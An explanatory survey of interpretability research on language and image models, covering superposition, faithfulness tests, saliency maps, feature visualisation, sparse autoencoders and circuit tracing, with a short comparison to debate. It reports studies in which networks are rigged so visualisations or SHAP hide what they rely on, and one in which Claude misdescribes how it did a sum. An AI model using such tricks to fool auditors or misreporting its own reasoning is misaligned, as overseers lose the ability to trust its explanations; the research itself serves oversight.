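# Presenting an AI's internal workings in human-readable form, and how this compares with debate

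## What it takes to make an AI's reasoning readable

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs and to present the findings in a form people can follow. It now mainly studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Programmers write each step of ordinary software and can usually find the line responsible for a result, but a language model has no such line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

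Unreadable reasoning is a problem for anyone who has to act on a model's output. A bank's auditor may need to know whether a scoring model discriminates, and a safety team may need to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so elsewhere. Some researchers translate the model's internal signals into pictures, labels or sentences. Others have two AIs argue over an answer in front of a judge, without examining the model's internals.

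### From one word to the next

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The small model used as an example in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and lists of 768 numbers. In larger models, each list has several thousand. The model then adds to each list a second one that depends only on the token's position, so that the numbers reflect word order. At this point the list for the last word, "is", contains nothing about France, and it would be the same for any other sentence with "is" in fifth place.

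The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it by adding something. The addition has two parts. In the attention step, the model brings in information from earlier positions, so the list for "is" can pick up something from "capital" and something from "France". In the feed-forward step, it computes on the list at that one position, and here the combination of "capital" and "France" can bring in something to do with Paris. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

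h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. An activation is such a list: the numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Because layers add to the list and do not replace it, researchers often picture a running total that flows through the network. They call it the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) builds its whole account of the architecture on it.

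To choose the next word, the model rescales the list from the last layer to a standard size and multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers, which gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so they are all positive and add up to 1. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets most of the probability. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

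Anyone who has the model's files can record every number at every step. Potts (2025) finds this encouraging, arguing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

### Why nobody can read the numbers directly

One obstacle is the quantity of numbers. A model with twelve layers and 768 numbers per list produces 5 × 768 × 12 = 46,080 numbers for the five-word prompt above, not counting everything computed inside the layers. Another is that the numbers have no labels. Training rewarded only good predictions, so nobody assigned a meaning to the 412th number, and it may not have one by itself.

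Researchers at first hoped that the natural unit would be the single neuron. In a language model, a neuron is a component of the feed-forward step that switches on more or less strongly depending on the incoming list, then adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the stream. If each neuron stood for one concept, a reader would only need to note which ones were on. Anthropic (2023) gives a well-known counterexample from the image-recognition network Inception v1, where one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

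The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to put them in. Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two numbers. It can give each concept its own direction, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. If the first number is −0.5, a researcher can't tell from that number alone whether B or C is present. The two numbers together identify the concept, provided that only one is present at a time. If B and C are both present, their sum is (−1, 0), which looks like a negative amount of A. This is why the hypothesis, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, requires each concept to be active only rarely. On this view, the meaning lies in directions that run across many numbers, and researchers have to find those directions before they can read them.

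Researchers disagree about how far this holds for current models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the classic examples of superposition, one of which Cammarata helped find. It attributes much of the apparent muddle to weak tools and faults in early architectures. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

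Even if these estimates are right, a reader still has a great many neurons to go through. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The number was about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest. This count is for preserving the model's predictions in general, and explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons. But nobody can read a list of 286,000 neurons, however well each is labelled.

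The concepts may also be unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than carrying as people do. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

### Legible, faithful, useful

Any readable account of a model therefore selects and simplifies, and it can go wrong in more than one way. For example, a bank's lending model might give most of its weight to the applicant's postcode, and incomes might be lower in the postcodes that count against people. The bank turns down an applicant and sends a letter with an automatically generated explanation that the applicant's income is too low.

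The letter is legible, meaning that the person who must act on it can understand it. It is not faithful, because it does not accurately describe the computation that produced the decision. An applicant who believes it may spend a year getting a better-paid job, apply again from the same address, and receive the same refusal. A complete printout of every multiplication the model performed would be faithful but illegible. A letter giving postcode as the main reason would be both legible and faithful, but its usefulness would depend on who was reading it and what they had to decide. It might be very useful to a regulator looking for discrimination, but a loan officer would learn almost nothing from it about whether this particular applicant would repay.

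An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what a model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, which improves their decisions. But none of the highlights accurately describe what the model did. They conclude that better decisions by users are no evidence of faithfulness.

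*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes an experiment that closely parallels the loan case. The experiment, by Slack and colleagues, involved SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Slack's team trained a model to base its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, and rigged it so that SHAP would credit something more innocent, such as age.

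Readers cannot be expected to notice when an explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility varies with the reader's knowledge and biases. The same caution applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because it can omit factors that affected the answer, according to *State over Tokens* (2025).

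Asking for perfect faithfulness would be a mistake, though. An explanation shorter than the computation loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect it to differ from what the model does on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. Some sceptics go further and hold that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them must grow too, until no one can use them. Potts reports this view and replies that researchers may still find better forms of explanation, which is a reason to keep trying but does not refute the sceptics.

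### Checking an explanation against the model

People can inspect the numbers inside a network, but they infer "the reasoning" from those numbers, so there is no original to compare an explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Four kinds of test are standard.

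The most direct method is to change an internal part of the model and watch the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher records activations while a model processes "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them, one at a time, while it processes "the capital of France is". If a swap moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation matters to the difference between the two prompts. The swap doesn't show what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city. A swap with no effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may have several pathways that can each produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this redundancy overdetermination and treats it as a basic difficulty for such experiments.

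Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Someone who believes the bank's letter will predict that a higher income turns the refusal into an approval. If a tester raises the income on the form but leaves the postcode unchanged, the model still refuses and the prediction fails. The result depends heavily on which inputs the tester changes. Income and postcode are correlated among the bank's ordinary customers, so the false explanation would predict the model's decisions fairly well for them. Even perfect predictions would show that an explanation matches the model's reasoning only if two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg note many tests tacitly rely on.

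A third option is to test the method on a mechanism that researchers have planted. They set a small network's weights by hand, or train a model to have a hidden habit, and then see whether the method recovers what they put there. This lets them check the method's output against a known answer, which they can't do for any ordinary model. But a planted mechanism may be simpler, or easier to find, than the ones that ordinary training produces.

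The last check uses an untrained network. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent test for AI, which is to apply the method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method still produces neat explanations, then neat explanations of the trained network are weak evidence of what it learned. A random network still produces different lists of numbers for different words, so a method may find real structure that was already in the input. The comparison should therefore measure how much more the method finds after training. The paper treats passing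 this test as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

### Looking inside, or judging an argument

Researchers who look inside a model start with numbers that are trivially true of its computation. It is hard to turn these numbers into a description that is short and clear enough to read but still true, and the four checks are meant to catch failures.

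Debate is an oversight method in which two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer. A weaker judge, which may be a person or a less capable AI, decides between them based on their arguments, without seeing the debaters' activations.

In the bank's case, one AI might defend the refusal while the other presents two applications, identical except for the postcode, on which the lending model reached opposite decisions. A judge who doesn't know what an activation is could follow that argument and overturn the refusal. The debate has to be legible for the judge to use it, and it bears directly on a decision. But it doesn't show what goes on inside the debaters, because an AI can argue for the right answer with good evidence and still have reached that answer in a quite different way.

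## Pictures: heatmaps, synthetic images and maps of activations

Many of the researchers who look inside networks began with pictures, and they developed the techniques mainly on image classifiers. These networks take in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and score each class in a fixed list, such as "feather" or "grey whale". The standard training set is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

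### Colouring the input

A saliency map, or heatmap, marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. Suppose a classifier took images of only two pixels, A and B, and computed its score for "dog" as 3 × A + 0.1 × B. A small change to A would change the score thirty times as much as the same change to B, so the map would show A bright and B dark.

A deep network has no single set of weights that holds for every photograph. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got round this by treating the network as roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one photograph:

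S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S(I) is the class score for image I, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, computes the whole list in one pass. Simonyan and colleagues then ignored the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and drew the result as an image.

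For text, the method gives one score per token. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) applied it to OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The word "France" got the highest score in the prompt "The capital of France is".

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a dog's ears have already pushed the score close to its maximum, making them slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the map leaves them dark even if deleting them would lower the score sharply. Researchers have devised variants to address this problem and the speckled look of raw gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through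 the network.

The variants can give quite different pictures of the same decision, and visual appeal often guided the choice among them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on visual appeal. They replaced a trained classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage. Raw gradients changed, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer, but Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM hardly changed.

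Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions stopped resembling the original almost at once. Someone looking only at the outline would have missed this change. In a second test, the team trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

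Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A heatmap that traces the bird may therefore look right only because it picks up edges in the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, which a map may highlight whatever the network has learned. The study instead used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The original failures may therefore be partly due to the choice of images. But the study also concludes that, even when done carefully, the test may be too weak to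 separate good methods from bad ones.

### Searching for the image that excites a unit

A heatmap concerns one input. Feature visualisation is an attempt to show what a unit responds to in general, where a unit is a neuron or, more often, a channel, meaning one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. The method runs training backwards, in a sense. It freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The version in Simonyan and colleagues' paper, which they used for class scores, looks for the image I that maximises

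S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. The search starts from a blank image or random noise, computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats.

The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that steers the search away from unwanted solutions. In the two-pixel example, with λ = 1, the best image has A = 1.5 and B = 0.05, which are the classifier's weights divided by two. Without the penalty there is no best image, because making A brighter always raises the score.

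Deep networks need stronger regularisers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that, without them, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly but that don't occur in real life. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes build up. A third is to confine the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most lifelike results, but a viewer may be unable to tell which parts came from the unit and which from the generator. Regularisers make the picture legible by adding the researchers' assumptions about what images look like, so the picture may not faithfully show what the unit responds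 to.

Olah and colleagues argue for synthetic images over the simpler option of showing people the photographs that activate the unit most, because features that often appear together in photographs are hard to separate. Dogs' eyes usually come with dogs' faces, so a row of dog photographs won't show which of the two a unit needs. Olah and colleagues also warn that a single synthetic image can mislead. For one unit, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. When they asked for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

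### Whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

If synthetic images isolate what drives a unit, people who see them should be able to predict its behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit in the image classifier Inception V1, some that activated it strongly and some weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with ordinary photographs, which the team had included as a baseline, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay participants.

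This task doesn't quite address the argument about dogs' eyes and faces, because a participant could succeed by matching whole scenes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore showed participants two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit depended on the eyes would reject the copy in which the patch hid them.

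The experiment used 323 online workers. Those who saw synthetic images got about 67 percent right, those who saw photographs or a mixture of the two got 66 to 67 percent, and those who saw no reference images got 60 percent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63 percent. Synthetic images thus helped a little, but they did not show the advantage over photographs that Olah and colleagues had claimed.

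In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine classifiers of different sizes, designs and training data, and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), and photographs worked better than synthetic images for every model.

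In the results so far, the two test photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the same study also tested people on photographs with slightly less extreme activations, such as those at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but had learned rather little about the rest of its behaviour.

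Synthetic images have improved since. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 174 participants in which a newer method, MACO, helped people choose correctly more often than Olah and colleagues' method did. The units came from the output layer, where each stands for a class people can already name, so the gain may not carry over to units deeper in the network.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the two-photograph task is also flawed, because participants can find the right answer by elimination, using the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong one. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0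 percent for one model and 53.6 percent for another. Comparing each model's score with its own baseline reverses the earlier ranking of the two.

Elimination may therefore explain some of the success in the earlier experiments, but it probably doesn't explain why photographs helped more than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had also tested people with a single strongly activating reference and no weak ones, so they couldn't use elimination. People still scored 73 percent with photographs, compared with 65 percent with synthetic images.

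Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that can't be solved by ruling out a wrong option. Participants studied a feature through a synthetic image, nine photographs and a heatmap of each photograph. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few components. The analysis covered 377 people and six models. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, so people learned something about where these features occur.

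Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much they understood. When describing features, they felt most confident about those of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but it came last on the clicking task and for agreement between people's descriptions. A safety team therefore couldn't rely on its staff's own judgment of whether they understood a model's features.

### Networks whose pictures mislead

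Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures show almost anything. They took two units of Inception V1, one that responded to feathers and one that responded to doughnuts, and added a small classifier to distinguish photographs from synthetic images. The classifier was right 99.49 percent of the time, because the search that produces synthetic images starts from noise and its results never look much like photographs. They then added a unit that copied the feather unit when the input was a photograph and the doughnut unit when it was synthetic.

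The new unit detects feathers in real images. Feature visualisation gives it only synthetic images and produces a picture of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a small further change, they could make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

A second method, which needed no classifier, added components that stay switched off for natural images and switch on only at the very high activations that the search reaches. In another network, this made all 512 units in one layer give nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. A company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could in principle use such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for outside auditors. They concede that this scenario may rarely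 be plausible.

Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues fed the synthetic image for a class, such as "cat", back into an unmodified Inception V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs of cats. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only towards the end. The network gives the synthetic cat a high "cat" score even though, in most layers, its activations resemble those from real cats no more than the activations from photographs of other classes do.

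They also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Feature visualisation finds the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses. Two units can share both images even though one responds strongly to nearly every other input and the other to almost none, so the images can't distinguish them. For neural networks in general, the two images therefore don't guarantee that a viewer can predict even whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees require strong assumptions, such as knowing that the response changes very slowly as the input changes.

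The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible networks, and the units that training produces may be much easier to predict. Participants who predicted responses correctly 82 percent of the time evidently learned something from the pictures. But that figure comes from the extremes of the range, where the theorem is least restrictive, and accuracy fell to near chance just below them, as the theorem suggests it might. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore a network but advise against using it to confirm a conclusion.

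### Flattening thousands of dimensions onto a page

An activation atlas gives an overview of a whole layer, which pictures of single units can't do because a layer may have hundreds of units that work in combination. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built one by running a million photographs through Inception V1 and recording the activation, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, at one random position in each. They used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange these lists as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, and laid a grid over the result. They then averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw an image of each average. In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads occupied one corner, with fur, legs and bare ground below them, and the ground blended into beaches and water.

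Some distortion is unavoidable. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, but a 512-dimensional space allows 513. If a layer represented a hundred concepts as equally far apart, any flat map would have to place some pairs closer together than others, and a viewer would see groupings that aren't there. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), which studies how this happens in another popular algorithm, cites theoretical work showing that any technique that reduces data to a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents which points are neighbours in almost all cases.

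UMAP and t-SNE prioritise keeping near neighbours together, so the gaps between clusters on the page may not correspond to distances in the original space. Analysts commonly interpret the gaps anyway, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025). Rerunning the algorithm can expose some unreliable layouts, but not all. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the layout is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise.

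An atlas adds distortions of its own. A cell's average can hide important features if the cell is too large, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. The atlas also shows only what was present in the sampled photographs.

The atlas can still lead to discoveries. Carter and colleagues compared the parts of it that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". One of the shark images resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and they suspected that a single detector was responding both to stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top classification changed to great white shark.

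They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, using patches of random noise for comparison. The classification flipped to the predicted class in about two in five cases, though not every pair of classes yielded a patch that worked. The evidence that the network confuses stitching with teeth comes from the pasted baseballs, so it would hold even if the atlas were badly distorted, although without the atlas probably nobody would have thought to try a baseball.

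### What people do with visual explanations

Much recent research on visual explanations collects people's opinions of them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked the heatmaps of four methods. Ratings like these measure plausibility, and a method that draws tidy outlines could score well but fail the weight-randomisation test.

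Specialists can be more critical of heatmaps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), clinicians examined heatmaps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The maps may still have been faithful, since a faithful map of a model that relies on the wrong regions would also look wrong to a radiologist.

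Studies of how explanations affect decisions are more informative, but their results are mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises several from medicine. In one, radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the particular image than when they compared it with typical cases. In another, people often followed the AI's suggestions even when these were wrong, unless the interface forced them to stop and think. An explanation that increases trust in the model even when it is wrong will do harm in those cases, though it will help when the model is right.

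For language models, the best-known pictures show the attention step. A typical diagram has lines connecting each word to the words it draws on most, and some of these patterns follow grammar, such as a line from "baked" to "cake". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how researchers first took these patterns as explanations and later treated them as sources of hypotheses. A researcher has to change the link from "baked" to "cake" to find out whether it affects the output.

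Eidt and Feldhus tested pictures of a language model's internal workings on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had limited experience with such models. The students used heatmaps of the prompt, a three-dimensional map of activations and a diagram of internal features, each with a caption written by a second AI. They answered multiple-choice questions about each kind of picture, and even the novices got 95 percent right. Because the pictures had captions, the score doesn't show how much the students could have worked out from the pictures alone.

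It also doesn't show that what the students understood was true of the model. An automatic check compared the captions with the data behind the pictures. For the gradient heatmaps, it confirmed 59 of 68 claims, leaving roughly one in eight unsupported. A caption that passes this check can still be wrong about the model if the heatmap is. The students rated the activation map as very clear, though it too reduces a high-dimensional space to three dimensions. They gave the heatmap the lowest score in the study for ease of use.

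## Labelled features and circuit diagrams

For language models, researchers have mostly replaced pictures with short written labels, such as "Texas" or "plural subject". A label like this only makes sense for a part of the network that represents one thing, and under the superposition hypothesis a single neuron often represents several. Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder to find directions in a model's activations that each represent one thing.

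### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary that it has learned:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, b is a constant, and each f is a weight that is zero or positive. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has numbers, but for any one activation nearly all the weights are zero. To compute a weight, the autoencoder multiplies each number in x by a learned number for that feature, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.

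Training adjusts the directions and the learned lists over many activations to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original activation, and the second penalizes the total size of the weights.

The three concepts that shared two numbers, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), show why the penalty is needed. Suppose a model has written concept B at strength 2, so that the activation is (−1, 1.74). The sum 2B reproduces this exactly, but so does A + 3B + C, because A, B and C add up to zero. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't distinguish the two sums. The weights total 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is what the model wrote. The penalty also lowers the weight for B slightly, from 2 to 1.9 when λ = 0.2. Some versions avoid this by keeping a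 fixed number of the largest weights and setting the rest to zero.

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, and the pressure to use few weights can make the autoencoder learn the wrong ones. Suppose one feature stands for cities and another for Paris. The autoencoder can include "city" in the Paris feature and leave the general feature off whenever the text mentions Paris, which uses one fewer weight. A reader who trusts the label "city" would then conclude, wrongly, that the model hadn't treated Paris as a city. This problem is called absorption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries. Another drawback is splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower features.

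*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions an assumption behind the whole approach, that a direction stands for the same concept at any strength. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. A label that fits a feature at one strength may therefore not fit it at another, although Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and the directions a model ordinarily uses may be more consistent.

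### Where the labels come from

The autoencoder's output is still numbers, such as a weight of 3.2 on feature 20,417. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature has its highest weights, and look for what the passages have in common. They may also check which next words the feature makes more or less likely. One feature in Google's small Gemma 2 model seems to activate at the ends of plural subjects. Large dictionaries have millions of features, so a second language model often reads the passages and writes the labels.

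Passages that look unrelated may share something the labeller can't detect. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in two different prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Cammarata had a similar problem with a neuron for the Titanic. A tool had assigned it unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

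A label written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly may describe little beyond those extreme responses, as happened when researchers labelled units in image classifiers from photographs.

### Drawing a graph for one prompt

Labelled features show what is present at one layer, but not how the model got from one layer to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for drawing the steps between a prompt and the next word in a diagram called an attribution graph.

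The first step is to train a transcoder to stand in for part of the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it predicts a feed-forward step's output from that step's input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. The team used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest had 30 million features and was trained to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

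Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward steps gives a replacement model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original half the time. The test left out easy words, those the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

A stand-in that disagrees with the original so often can't explain a particular answer, so the team adapts it to one prompt at a time. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also fix the attention patterns at the values recorded from the original model. The adapted version reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss.

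The team then draws the graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next words. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from times the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature is active at 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. If a "capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term adds 0.3, "say Austin" receives 3.5, more than half of it from "Texas".

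Roughly a hundred features are active for each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The team therefore prunes nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that these simplifications are subjective and lose further information.

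A graph made this way is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing that model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

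### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example from the same study concerns arithmetic. To see what each feature responded to, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

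The graph for 36 + 59 had two parallel routes. One worked with rough sizes, with features for adding something near 57 leading to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a kind of lookup entry for that pair, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

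The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers drew a graph for its answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues put the mismatch down to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do them by a separate process that need not produce the same method.

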